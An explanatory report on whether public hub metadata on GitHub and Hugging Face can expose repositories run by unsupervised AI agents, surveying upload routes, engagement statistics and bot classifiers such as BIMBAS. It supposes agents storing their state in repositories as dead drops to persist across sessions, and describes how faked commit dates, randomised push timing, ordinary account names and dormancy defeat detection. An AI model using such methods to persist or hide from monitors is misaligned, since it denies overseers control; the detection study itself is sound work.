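# Can repository activity metadata reveal a repository run by an autonomous AI agent?

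## What a hub records about a repository, and who can see it

GitHub and Hugging Face are hubs, which are public services that host repositories, or shared folders of code, AI models or datasets. A hub also keeps activity metadata for each repository, such as when a change arrived, which account sent it, how often people downloaded the result and whether anybody responded. Software researchers have long studied these records, mostly to learn how people build programs together. An AI agent, a system that chooses its own steps toward a goal, can upload files through a hub account much as a person can. The question is whether activity metadata could reveal a repository that an agent maintains while no human directs or checks it.

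Suppose a dataset repository receives a new file every six hours. It has no likes or comments, and a single client (apparently one program on one machine) downloads each file soon after it arrives. This activity could look much the same from the outside whether or not a person is in charge. A hydrologist may have set up a river gauge to publish its readings there, and may check it every spring. A company may be testing a coding agent and having its engineers read every result. Or an agent may be saving its own notes for a later session to collect.

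### Repositories, commits and pushes

Unlike an ordinary shared folder, a repository keeps its own history. Both hubs keep this history with Git, a free tool that most software developers already use. A contributor usually clones the repository (downloads a full copy), edits the files on their own computer, and bundles the edits into a commit, a saved revision with a short message. The commit exists only on that computer until the contributor pushes it (sends it to the hub). One push can include a week's worth of commits.

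The hub has to identify the account behind each push. Programs usually authenticate with an access token, a long string that the hub issues to an account and that works like a password. Anything that holds the token can act as the account, so the token doesn't identify who or what is using it.

Hugging Face's beginner's guide, *Getting Started with Repositories*, describes how to add files through the website, with a terminal command, or with Git. On the website, a person clicks "Add file" and writes a message. The terminal command runs the same upload functions that a Python script can call directly, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*. An older Hugging Face guide, *Upload files to the Hub*, describes a function that sends files over HTTP, the standard web protocol, from a machine without Git installed.

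An API upload is a change that a program sends with a token rather than through the web page. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from software.) A few lines of Python can make an API upload every ten minutes for as long as the machine stays on, but a person who types the upload command in a terminal also makes one.

### One upload, step by step

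Take the six-hourly dataset again, and suppose that the program behind it uses Git.

The program writes the new file and makes a commit. Git gives the commit an identifier and attaches an author name, an email address, a date and the message. The sample in Git's *Viewing the Commit History* has all of these. Its author is Scott Chacon, its message reports a changed version number, and its date is "Mon Mar 17 21:52:11 2008 -0700". The "-0700" means seven hours behind universal time, so a commit also suggests which time zone the author's computer was using. Git takes the name and email from settings on that computer, and nobody checks them at this stage.

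Next the program connects to the hub and presents its token. The hub's server can then make its own record of the time the request arrived, the account, the specific token, the IP address the request came from, and the name the client software sends. The address, token and client name are part of hub-side telemetry, the records that only the hub's operator holds.

If the server accepts the push, GitHub publishes an event. Every event includes an identifier, the type of event, the account behind it (the "actor"), the repository, the time, and whether the event is visible to everyone. A push event adds a number for the push, the branch it went to (a branch is one line of development within a repository), and the latest commit before and after. When somebody creates or deletes a branch, the event also records whether a user or a deploy key did it. A deploy key is a credential that belongs to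 one repository instead of a person, and it is typically used by a server. A deploy key in this field is therefore a small public hint of automation, but it is easy to avoid because a script can run just as well on a user's own token.

After that, other people may react. On GitHub, each star (a public bookmark), fork (a copy under another account) or issue (a bug report or request) produces an event that records who acted and when. On Hugging Face, reactions appear on the repository's page, which *On the Suitability of Hugging Face Hub for Empirical Studies* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, 2023) describes as having three tabs. The card tab holds the description and, for models and datasets, the download figure. The files tab has the commit history, and the community tab has discussions and pull requests (changes that contributors ask the maintainer to accept). For the six-hourly dataset,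 the community tab would be empty, and the download figure, whatever exactly it counts, would be the only public trace of the one client.

### Commit time and push time

The upload above produced at least two times, and they deserve different amounts of trust. Microsoft's *Git dates*, written for users of the company's own hosting service, Azure DevOps, separates three:

- The author date is when somebody originally made the commit.
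- The commit date is when somebody applied it to the branch. It's often the same, but in Microsoft's worked example the author amends a commit and the two dates end up 42 seconds apart.
- The push date is when the commit reached the server.

The contributor controls both dates inside the commit. Git has a standard option for setting the author date, and two standard environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) that cover both dates. Git's *Date formats* lists the formats they accept. But the push date, as Microsoft notes, isn't available in the contributor's local copy.

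Some commit times are wrong, either by accident or on purpose. The history of the Go programming language opens with a commit by Brian Kernighan dated 1972, decades before Git existed. *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* calls this an obvious homage to Kernighan's "hello world" program, and attributes accidental errors to badly configured computers. The study kept only activity from 1991 to 2020, assumed the remaining timestamps were correct, and relied on monthly totals to smooth out small errors. Monthly totals are fine for measuring growth over thirty years, but they can't show whether an account goes quiet at night.

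A developer's blog post, *git is hard, but time travel in git is easy*, describes a more everyday case. The developer changed a computer's clock to reproduce a calendar bug, fixed the bug, and pushed the fix. The developer was surprised when GitHub displayed the false date, having assumed that GitHub dated commits by its own clock, as it does when someone opens a pull request.

The contributor's machine supplies a commit's time, which can be false, while the hub's server records the time of a push itself. A program could make forty commits in one afternoon and date them across two months of weekday mornings. The commit history would resemble an office worker's, but the push record would show that all the commits arrived at once. That pattern alone wouldn't prove deceit, because someone who worked offline for two months would leave the same one. Push times can also be misleading even when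 they are accurate, because the uploader chooses when to push, and a program could wait until nine on Monday.

Changes made on the hub itself are an exception. When a person edits a file through the website, the hub's machine creates the commit and its clock supplies the date.

### Who sees which record

The records sort roughly as follows for a public repository, with one row for private ones.

| Record | Where the value comes from | Who can see it |
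|---|---|---|
| Author name, email, message, author date, commit date | The contributor's machine, for commits made with Git | Anyone |
| Push time, pushing account, branch | The hub's server | Anyone, on GitHub |
| Stars, likes, forks, issues, discussions | Other users act, and the server dates the action | Anyone |
| Download total | The hub's server | Anyone, on Hugging Face |
| Recent visitor and clone counts | The hub's server | On GitHub, the people who run the repository |
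| Events in a private repository | The hub's server | The owner and the people the owner lets in |
| IP address, token used, each individual download | The hub's server | The hub |
| Name of the client software | The client, which can give any name it likes | The hub |

Anyone can read a public repository's recent events on GitHub without logging in, but older events are harder to get. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for events*, a timeline goes back 30 days and holds at most 300 events, and a new event may take anywhere from 30 seconds to six hours to appear. *A Dataset of Bot and Human Activities in GitHub*, by Chidambaram, Decan and Mens, tracked known bots and human contributors from November 2022 to March 2023. It queried every account every six hours but still had to drop 69 bots and 28 people who had produced more events than the API could return. GitHub's own automation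 account often produces 300 events in under a minute. A separate project, GH Archive, saves the whole public stream in hourly files, but these are hard to search because sixty days of them take up more than a terabyte, according to Chidambaram and colleagues.

For a single GitHub repository, the activity view is an easier route. This page lists pushes, merges and branch changes and connects them to authenticated users, meaning accounts that logged in rather than names typed into a commit, according to GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository*. Before the page launched in May 2023, anyone who wanted to see a repository's pushes had to contact GitHub's support staff, according to GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view*. The page also shows force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history instead of adding to it. Some developers disliked this, and DevClass,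 a news site for programmers, quoted one who thought it dangerous for strangers to see force pushes, since people use them to remove passwords and keys they uploaded by mistake. It also means that a maintainer who rewrites the commit history still leaves a record of the rewriting.

Hugging Face records different data. Castaño, Martínez-Fernández and Franch (2024), in *Lessons Learned from Mining the Hugging Face Repository*, could retrieve likes, downloads, creation dates, commit histories and discussions for more than 380,000 models. The hub's versioning system keeps old files and commit messages, but not past download counts or how users interacted with a model. An outsider who wants to know whether downloads follow uploads has to collect the counts repeatedly over time, because nobody can reconstruct them later from public data.

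And all of this assumes a public repository. Both hubs offer private ones, whose activity an outsider can't see at all.

### Who or what is in charge

Four kinds of management could lie behind the six-hourly dataset.

- A person uploads each file, by hand or with a command.
- A scripted bot carries out fixed steps that somebody wrote in advance. The river gauge is one.
- A supervised agent picks its own steps, but a person set the task and checks what comes out.
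- An unsupervised agent maintains the account or repository while no person directs or checks it.

GitHub adds "[bot]" to the displayed name of a program registered as a GitHub App. Many bots lack this label because they run on ordinary user accounts. Of the 890 known bots that Chidambaram and colleagues started from, 165 were Apps, 685 were ordinary accounts and 40 had disappeared. The label also doesn't show whether an App is a twenty-line script or the front end of an AI agent, or whether a person reads its output.

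Activity metadata bears directly on whether a human typed each upload, but not on whether a human is responsible for it. Nobody types the river gauge's uploads, for example, but the hydrologist chose the schedule, owns the token and can switch it off. An upload every six hours for a year, weekends and holidays included, is decent evidence that no one is pressing a key each time. But a supervised agent and an unsupervised one could send exactly the same requests, and the hub doesn't record whether somebody reads the results, pays for the machine or would notice if it went wrong.

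Supervision also comes in degrees. A researcher may start an agent, read its output daily for a month, then weekly, then forget about it. At some point the agent becomes unsupervised, but no new kind of record appears when this happens. A researcher can also forget about a script, so a repository that nobody watches may not be run by an AI agent.

### Active and dormant repositories

Repositories are worth examining mainly because an agent could use one for storage. A running agent depends on files such as its instructions, its notes on what it has done, and perhaps the code that starts it. If the process stops because someone shuts down the machine or the money runs out, any files stored only on that machine may be lost. Files in a repository would survive, and another session on another machine could clone them and continue from where the earlier one stopped. A repository used to leave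 data for another program or session to collect later is called a dead drop, a term from espionage.

An active repository of this sort would keep producing records because every save is another upload, but a dormant one produces very few. It might receive its files in one afternoon and then sit untouched for months until a single download. On GitHub, its public timeline would be empty after 30 days. Cloning a public repository doesn't produce a public event, so the download might show only in a counter or in the hub's own logs. Hugging Face also offers Storage Buckets, which it describes as "non-versioned, mutable object storage". A program can overwrite a file there without adding to any commit history.

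Four signals might help identify a repository run by an autonomous AI agent. Commits and pushes could be too regular, or too evenly spread around the clock, for a person. Every change could come from a program using a token, with none made through the web page. Access logs could show that one client, or a small group of related clients, does all the downloading. And the repository could receive no likes, stars, discussions or outside contributions over a long stretch of steady uploads.

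## How much ordinary hub activity is automated, and how little is visited

Most public repositories on Hugging Face have one contributor and no likes or comments, and programs upload a great many of them. A search for automated repositories with no likes or comments will mostly find ones that belong to students, companies and hobbyists. Surveys of repositories make it possible to estimate how many results would not be run by autonomous agents, although most of these surveys cover models rather than datasets, and Hugging Face rather than GitHub.

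### Likes, discussions and downloads

The most complete count dates from October 2023, when the hub had about an eighth as many models as it has now. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, collected the public records of 348,181 models, 65,761 datasets and 156,642 Spaces (small web applications run on the hub).

| Per repository, October 2023 | Models: median | Models: mean | Models: maximum | Datasets: median | Datasets: maximum |
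|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0 | 1.14 | 9,314 | 0 | 3,493 |
| Discussions | 0 | 0.28 | 3,006 | 0 | 79,256 |
| Downloads, past 30 days | 0 | 1,694 | 65,729,394 | 0 | 9,651,261 |
| Commits | 3 | 7.28 | 75,653 | 4 | 314,813 |
| People who made commits | 1 | 1.06 | 18 | 1 | 100 |

The mean of about 1,700 downloads per model in a month is misleading, because 1% of models accounted for 99% of downloads and 71% had none. Among models, 91% had no likes and 84% had no discussions. Among datasets, 88% had no likes and 91% had no discussions, and 96% of Spaces had no discussions.

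By the standards of 2023, the six-hourly dataset with its one regular downloader would have been busier than most, since 70% of datasets had no downloads in the past month. (Its client might not have shown up in the figure, because the hub then counted dataset downloads only when they came through one particular function.)

More recent counts are less complete but show a similar pattern. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, listed 2,669,509 public models on 28 February 2026. To compare popular models with unpopular ones, they removed models less than six months old, which hadn't had time to attract attention, and repositories under 300 MiB, which often contain no model. Of the 967,002 that remained, only 66,909 (7%) had two or more likes.

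Lifetime downloads are low too, though the published figures disagree. In its spring report on open source, Hugging Face (2026) said that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads. TheCUBE Research, an analyst firm, put the share at 85.6% in August, with 1.5% of repositories accounting for 99.2% of all downloads. Growth in the number of models can't explain the difference. The hub grew from 2.43 million public models in January to 2.96 million in August, so even if every added model had stayed under 200 downloads, the share would have risen only from 50% to about 59%. The two sources probably count differently. Even by the lower figure, more than a million models have had fewer than 200 downloads.

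It also isn't unusual for a repository to have no description, or one that a program obviously wrote. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models and found that a third had no model card, the page that is supposed to explain what a model does. Versions that other people had built from an existing model tended to have shorter cards than the original, and those cards more often used templates or automatically generated text.

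Many repositories get little attention for ordinary reasons. Most people on the hub work alone. Of the models in the 2023 survey, 87% had a single contributor, and 89% of developers had never committed to the same model repository as anyone else. A student who uploads a homework model may only want to load it on another computer. Even when an open model does attract attention, engagement peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face.

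A repository can also be heavily used and get almost no visible reaction. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report, gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers for search engines. Other software downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months, but it had only 5,156 likes, or about one for every 300,000 downloads. Even among models with at least two likes, Wu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between likes and downloads (0.36, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

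Conversely, some of the visible reaction comes from programs. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023) found accounts called SFconvertbot and librarian-bot among the most common authors on the hub. A bot that offers a file conversion through a pull request leaves an entry in the community tab, even if no person has looked at the repository. In the 2023 survey, one dataset had 79,256 discussions, but after the researchers removed bots, no dataset had more than 64 people who had started one. Programs probably opened nearly all of the 79,256. People can also buy stars on GitHub. So neither the presence of a few likes or comments nor their absence shows whether an autonomous agent runs a repository.

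Osborne and colleagues found no strong correlation between the number of commits and any kind of engagement, so people who frequently update a model can't expect more likes for it. A lack of engagement may therefore not be much more suspicious in a repository that is still being updated, even though most repositories without engagement are abandoned.

Castaño and colleagues used an algorithm to sort about 380,000 models into two groups by how actively their owners maintained them. The more active group had 62,818 models, which averaged 29 commits each and eight days between commits. Across the whole hub, 9% of models had at least one like. Even if half of the more active group did, roughly 31,000 models in 2023 would have had frequent updates and no likes. The hub has grown eightfold since then.

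Roughly nine in ten ordinary model repositories have no likes or only one, and in 2023 more than eight in ten had no discussions. Even if every agent-run repository had no likes, a lack of likes would be only about 1.1 times as common among them as among ordinary repositories. It is therefore close to useless for finding agent-run repositories, although an investigator could set aside a repository that has real outside contributors.

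### Uploads by programs

An outsider can often tell that a file was uploaded through the API, because Hugging Face's Python library adds a commit message ending in "with huggingface_hub" when the user doesn't write one. But a lot of legitimate work depends on the API, and some of it looks very much like an agent saving its own files.

Training runs are the closest match to how an agent would use a dead drop. To train a model, a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers over many thousands of steps, and a crash can destroy days of work. The program therefore saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, and can push each one to the hub. If the machine fails, another machine downloads the latest checkpoint and continues the training.

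Checkpoints can produce very high commit counts. In November 2023, Castaño and colleagues found a model repository, CivitAI_model_info, with 97,237 commits. Its name suggests a catalogue of models from Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, though the paper doesn't say. They attributed most of the abnormally high counts to automatic commits through the API, such as an update of the model file at every training step, and warned that such counts give an illusion of high maintenance. Among the hundred most popular models, where people had done much of the work, the highest count was 185.

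Some organisations publish checkpoints so that other researchers can study how a model changes during training. Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, releases intermediate checkpoints along with its training data and evaluations. By Hugging Face's count, Ai2 publishes more new artifacts each year than any other organisation the company tracks.

**Scheduled refreshes**, such as the river gauge's, keep a dataset up to date. Hugging Face's library documentation describes a tool for this, CommitScheduler, which runs in the background and pushes a folder on the user's machine to the hub at a fixed interval. The interval is five minutes unless the user changes it, so a folder that keeps changing could produce 288 commits in a day. If nothing in the folder has changed, the tool skips that commit, which leaves a gap of ten or fifteen minutes in the record.

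A typical use for CommitScheduler is to save the feedback a Space collects from its visitors to a dataset, since a Space can lose its local files when it restarts. The tool can also squash the history after each commit, collapsing all earlier commits into one to keep the repository from slowing down. A dataset with a single commit may therefore have received thousands of uploads. An investigator who treated a rewritten history as a sign of concealment would wrongly flag people who had only turned on a performance option.

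Robots produce a growing share of this data. The number of robotics datasets on the hub rose from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, according to Hugging Face. IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn figures, describes thousands of people recording and uploading telemetry from their own robots. A dataset with no likes that receives logs from a hobbyist's robot arm would match an agent's repository on both engagement and upload route.

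**Mass conversion** means republishing other people's models in a different format. One such format is GGUF, which is used to run language models on ordinary computers. Converting a model to GGUF usually also involves quantizing it, which means storing its numbers less precisely to make the files smaller. The work is mechanical, so one volunteer with a script can convert hundreds of models and create a repository for each. The AI Wire reports that by August 2026 the hub had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of the conversions. The number of repositories that declare the GGUF format grew by 464% in seven months.

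Batches like these can distort figures for the entire hub. Castaño and colleagues traced a peak in the average number of commits per model in the third quarter of 2020 to a single organisation, Helsinki-NLP, which had uploaded more than 300 models with many small commits.

SFconvertbot offers model owners a copy of their files converted to safetensors, a format that can't hide executable code. Its commits appear in other people's repositories, so a model whose owner works entirely by hand may still have a machine-made commit in its history.

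A **mirror** is a copy of a repository that a program keeps in sync with an original hosted elsewhere. The database PostgreSQL, for example, has its main repository on its own server and a mirror on GitHub. A mirror's commits keep the times when people wrote them, while its pushes follow the copying program's schedule. An investigator might compare commit times with push times to catch a program that fakes office hours, but that comparison would also flag mirrors.

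**Dependency-update bots** are found mostly on GitHub. A software project usually relies on dozens of packages that other people maintain. Dependabot, a service built into GitHub, checks for new versions on a schedule the maintainer chooses, such as daily or weekly, and opens a pull request when it finds one. The maintainer can also set the repository to accept these requests automatically when the tests pass. The project's dependencies are then updated without anyone reading the changes, and this requires no AI.

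Coding agents with human users use the same routes. According to Hugging Face, agents such as Claude Code and Codex build datasets and push them to the hub through its library, and have made tens of millions of requests of all kinds. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts 214.1 million commits and pull requests attributed to such agents on public GitHub.

None of the surveys sorts repositories by upload route, so the percentage uploaded through the API is unknown. GGUF conversions of a single model family number in the tens of thousands, and innocent repositories with API uploads could easily make up most of the hub. Checking them one at a time is also impractical, because IT之家 puts the number of new repositories in the first ten months of 2026 at about two million, or some 6,600 a day.

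### Working hours and intervals

People sleep and most take weekends off, so their commit times should reflect this. In *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?*, Claes and colleagues (2018) tested this on 86 large open-source projects. About two thirds of the developers mainly kept office hours (10:00 to 18:00) and didn't usually commit at night or at weekends. Habits varied widely between projects and individuals.

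Claes and colleagues were interested in whether commit times could reveal stress, and concluded that this would first require a baseline for each person. A search for agents needs the same baseline, because a commit at three in the morning means little if the account belongs to somebody who has worked nights for years. An investigator who flagged every account that didn't keep office hours would flag about a third of the developers they studied.

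Those were large projects with long histories, though. The median model on Hugging Face had three commits in 2023, which give only two intervals. If both intervals are about 27 minutes, a scheduler could have produced them, but so could a person who uploaded a model and then corrected its description twice. Even if commits arrived at random, the two intervals would be within 10% of each other about one time in twenty, which would mean about 53,000 false alarms per million repositories with three commits.

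The test for sleep also fails with so few commits. The times of day of three commits divide a 24-hour clock face into three gaps, at least one of which must be eight hours or longer. Any repository with three commits is therefore consistent with a person who sleeps eight hours a night in some time zone, even if a program uploaded them at random times.

The test is more accurate with more commits. The table gives the chance that such a program would still leave an eight-hour gap in the times of day at which it commits, and so look like a person who sleeps.

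| Commits at random times of day | Chance of a gap of eight hours or more |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 12 | 14% |
| 20 | 0.9% |

Twenty commits would be enough evidence about somebody's sleep if they came at independent times. But commits tend to arrive in bunches, and twenty from two busy afternoons reveal little more about sleep than two commits would. Of the models that Castaño and colleagues examined, 71% had fewer than five commits.

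Commits in the same study were strongly bunched, with a median of 27 minutes between them and a mean of 52.6 days. The typical owner seems to upload the files, fix a few things within the hour, and then stop committing. In the less active of the study's two groups (319,477 models), the longest stretch without a commit averaged 256 days. A dormant dead drop would therefore have much the same commit history as most repositories on the hub.

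Timing is more useful for a repository that is still active. After a year, the dataset updated every six hours would have 1,460 commits, too evenly spaced to have been made by hand. The number of commits would also stand out, since three quarters of datasets had seven or fewer in 2023. A long, regular record therefore narrows the search a great deal, but the repositories that remain are those where scheduled refreshes, checkpoints and mirrors are most common.

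So at least seven in ten innocent models have too few commits for timing to be evidence either way. If that share has held since 2023, around 860,000 of the 2.96 million models on the hub in August 2026 have five commits or more, and none of these surveys measured how many of those receive commits on an automated schedule. An investigator could get more data by pooling commits from all of an account's repositories. This works best for prolific accounts, but on Hugging Face those include SFconvertbot, librarian-bot and the volunteers who convert hundreds of models.

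## Experiments that separate scripted bots from people

Since 2020, software researchers have built programs that sort GitHub accounts into bots and people. They mostly wanted cleaner data, because counting scripts as developers distorts studies of how developers work. The best programs classify about 90% of active accounts correctly. But they were trained on bots that researchers had already recognised, and much of the evidence they use doesn't exist for a repository where one account only uploads files.

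### How researchers build and score a classifier

Researchers first collect accounts and label each one as a bot or a person, often with two people judging it independently. They then compute features, which are numbers that describe the account, such as how many repositories it works in. A training program takes the features and labels for some of the accounts and looks for combinations of features that go with each label. The result is often a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions such as "more than five kinds of activity?" Finally, the researchers test the model on accounts they held back, because a model can score well on its training accounts just by fitting patterns that don't hold for other accounts.

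Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues (2020), in *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots*, tested a classifier called BoDeGHa on 2,000 held-back accounts, of which 211 were bots. It flagged 205 accounts. Of these, 192 were bots and 13 were people, and it missed the other 19 bots. Three scores summarise this:

- Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are bots. Here it is 192 out of 205, or 94%.
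- Recall is the share of bots that the classifier flagged, which is 192 out of 211, or 91%.
- F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. Here it is 0.92. A classifier that flags everybody has perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 is low unless most accounts are bots.

Accuracy would be a misleading measure on this test, because a program that labeled every account a person would have been right 89% of the time without finding a single bot. The paper's headline F1 of 0.98 can also mislead, because it averages the scores for bots and people, and most of the accounts were people. The F1 for bots alone is 0.92.

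### Names, messages and files

Dey, Mousavi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code*, found no systematic method for recognising bots in earlier work, so they built one called BIMAN. They used an archive of 1.7 billion commits from 34 million author IDs, each a combination of a name and an email address. BIMAN combines three methods:

- **Author name.** A rule looks for "bot" with no letters directly before or after it, so that Abbot doesn't count.
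- **Message templates.** A program groups an author's commit messages by similarity. An author with many messages and few groups is probably filling in a template. One bot wrote "update html" on all 739 of its commits.
- **Files touched.** A random forest uses six features, including how many types of file the author has changed and how much the number of files varies between commits. Bots tended to change fewer types of file, but more files at a time.

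About 99% of the accounts that the name rule flagged were bots, but it flagged only 25 of the 67 author IDs associated with eleven well-known bots.

For the other methods, Dey and colleagues reported AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person (0.5 would be guesswork). Message templates reached only 0.70, because some bots copy messages that people wrote and some people repeatedly write "Initial Commit". The files method reached 0.89. The three methods combined had a median AUC of 0.90, but the researchers had only 134 author IDs for training and testing the combination, and each test used about 27 of them.

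They also tried features based on time, such as the hours at which an author committed, and dropped them because they didn't help. One reason may be that many bots keep human hours. Dey and colleagues sorted 454 bots with more than 1,000 commits each by their activity over the day:

| Pattern | Share of bots | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Active more or less evenly around the clock | 22% | Publishes exchange rates every hour |
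| Active at a few fixed hours | 28% | Rebuilds a website once a day |
| Active mainly in working hours, like a person | 36% | Responds when people open pull requests |
| No clear pattern | 14% | Does two unrelated jobs |

Searching for accounts that are active around the clock would therefore miss more than a third of these very busy bots. The hours were also based on commit times, which can be false.

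BoDeGHa, the classifier in the scoring example, uses comments on issues and pull requests instead of commits. Its features are the numbers of comments, empty comments and groups of similar comments, and how unevenly the comments are spread across those groups. One bot's comments fell into two groups, one asking people to sign a licence agreement and one thanking them for signing. About 41% of people had left at least one empty comment, usually by opening a pull request without describing it, compared with 7% of bots.

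The method worked less well on commit messages, which are usually a single line. In *Evaluating a bot detection model on git commit messages*, Golzadeh, Decan and Mens (2021) retrained it on data from the BIMAN study, covering 6,922 contributors, and called the new version BoDeGiC. Its average precision was 0.80. It missed a quarter of the bots and misclassified 16% of the people as bots.

*BotHunter* (Abdellatif, Wessel and colleagues, 2022) combined these kinds of evidence with the account's profile, using 19 features computed for 5,107 accounts, 87% of which belonged to people. It reported a precision of 95.7%, a recall of 89.4% and an F1 of 92.4%. These scores are averages over ten rounds of training on nine tenths of the accounts and testing on the rest, with no separate test set.

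The two most useful features were the account's display name and its login. The login contained "bot" for 71% of the bots and 1% of the people. BotHunter had a perfect score on one subset of 1,938 accounts, 40 of which were bots. Abdellatif and colleagues attributed this score to most of those bots having "bot" in their names.

A name like that only helps identify bots that are openly labelled as bots. In *A Bot Identification Model and Tool Based on GitHub Activity Sequences*, Chidambaram, Decan and Mens ran BotHunter on 860 accounts with and without its name features. Without them, its recall for bots fell from 93% to 59%. Someone hiding an automated account can easily give it an ordinary name, so 59% is the better guide to BotHunter's recall on hidden bots. Even that figure assumes that hidden bots are otherwise at least as easy to detect as the bots in the test.

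### A timing feature, worked through

Later classifiers rely more on how an account behaves. One of their features is how regular the gaps between activities are. Suppose the river gauge and a student each push to GitHub six times in 30 hours, which gives five gaps each.

| Account | Gaps between pushes, in hours | Mean gap | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| River gauge | 6.0, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1, 6.0 | 6 | 0.005 |
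| Student | 0.3, 0.2, 24, 0.5, 5 | 6 | 0.70 |

The mean gap is the same, so it can't separate the two accounts. The Gini coefficient can. Economists use it to measure inequality of income, and it is 0 when all the values are equal and close to 1 when one value accounts for nearly everything. To calculate it:

1. Take the difference between every pair of gaps and add the differences up. Five gaps make ten pairs. The total is 0.8 hours for the gauge and 104.6 for the student.
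2. Multiply the square of the number of gaps by the mean gap. For both accounts this is 25 × 6 = 150.
3. Divide the first number by the second. This gives 0.8 / 150 = 0.005 for the gauge and 104.6 / 150 = 0.70 for the student.

Real accounts overlap far more than these two. In *Distinguishing Bots From Human Developers Based on Their GitHub Activity Types*, Chidambaram, Decan and Mens compared 305 bots with 408 people, all with at least 30 recorded activities. Bots were more regular, but the reported effect size implies that a randomly chosen bot would have a lower Gini coefficient than a randomly chosen person only about 71% of the time. Bots also moved between repositories faster, with a median of 0.85 hours against 2.77 for people, and the bot would be faster in about 64% of such random pairs.

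The number of activity types an account performed was much better for telling bots from people. The median bot performed 3 types and the median person 13. In about 94% of pairs of one bot and one person, the bot would have performed fewer types.

A script can also easily fake irregular timing. If the gauge's script waited a random time between zero and twelve hours before each push, it would still push every six hours on average, but its Gini coefficient would rise to about 0.33. If it copied the student's gaps, its coefficient would equal the student's. A bot that responds to people needs no such changes, because its gaps already depend on when those people are active.

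### BIMBAS

Chidambaram, Decan and Mens built a classifier called BIMBAS from this kind of evidence and described it in a November 2024 preprint. It ignores names and text. They labelled 1,035 bots and 1,115 people who were active on GitHub in the spring of 2024, and downloaded up to 300 recent public events for each. They then translated the events into 24 types of activity. For example, GitHub uses a single event type for opening, closing and reopening an issue, but BIMBAS counts these separately.

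From each account's sequence of activities they computed 45 features. Five are simple figures, such as the number of activity types and the number of people or organisations whose repositories the account works in. The other forty come from eight measurements, each summarised in five ways (the mean, the median, two measures of spread and the Gini coefficient). Four of the eight involve time:

- the time between one activity and the next
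- the time between consecutive activities of different types
- the time an account spends on a run of activities in one repository
- the time between activities in different repositories

The researchers dropped seven features that added nothing, which left 38. They tried about 13,000 combinations of learning methods and settings on 60% of the accounts. The best method was gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They then ran the final model and the older tools on the other 860 accounts (414 bots and 446 people).

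| Method | Precision for bots | Recall for bots | F1 for bots | Accounts with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bot" anywhere in the name | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0 |
| BoDeGHa (comments) | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 392 |
| BoDeGiC (commit messages) | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 627 |
| BotHunter (profile, activity and text) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1 |
| BIMBAS (activity only) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0 |

BIMBAS found 377 of the 414 bots and wrongly flagged 50 of the 446 people, or 11%. BotHunter did better overall, but the researchers think this is because two thirds of the bots in their dataset had "bot" in their names. BIMBAS's result is more informative for finding an account that isn't labeled as a bot. It shows that activity metadata alone can separate known bots from known developers fairly well.

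Most of that success comes from measuring how narrow an account's work is, which four of the five most important features describe. The median bot in the test set performed 4 types of activity, compared with 10 for people, and worked in repositories belonging to one owner, compared with 4 for people. It also repeated each type of activity many more times. The only timing feature in the top five was the time between activities of different types, with a median of about 11 seconds for bots and 7.5 minutes for people.

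This is a problem for anyone applying the same approach to dataset repositories. The test set contained only one person who did nothing but push commits, and BIMBAS classified that person as a bot. Such people are rare in GitHub's busy collaborative projects, but many people use Hugging Face this way. A model that treats narrow work as a sign of automation could flag a large share of them. Chidambaram and colleagues think that another platform would very likely need a newly trained model.

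BIMBAS also mistook some bots for people. One was a mirroring bot, an understandable error because every activity it copied had started with a person. Another was bot-gradle, which performed nine types of activity and typically took 18 minutes to switch from one type to another.

### Accounts with too few events

BIMBAS runs inside a command-line tool called RABBIT. If an account has fewer than five recent events, the tool reports "Unknown". Otherwise it gives a label and a confidence score, which depends on how far the model's estimated probability is from 50%. For example, an account with an estimated 60% chance of being a bot is labeled "Bot" with a confidence of only 0.2.

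BIMBAS can label an account from five events, but the label is not reliable. Given only the latest eight activities of each account, it got 25% of accounts wrong. With 25 activities it got 16% wrong, and its error rate stayed below 10% only with 107 or more activities.

The first version of the tool was also less accurate on accounts with few events. In *RABBIT*, Chidambaram, Mens and Decan (2024) used a simpler model with six features, including the Gini coefficient of the gaps. They trained and tested it on 644 bots and 691 people, and its precision, recall and F1 were all 0.92 on the held-back accounts. It correctly classified 86% of accounts with up to 100 events, 94% of those with 101 to 200, and 98.5% of those with more.

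The dataset that updates every six hours would have about 120 pushes a month if it were on GitHub, enough for a fairly confident label. A dormant dead drop would get "Unknown". That category has probably grown since the researchers ran their tests, because GitHub has cut its event history from 90 days to 30. An account that pushes every ten days would have had about nine events under the old limit, enough for a label, but has only about three under the new one.

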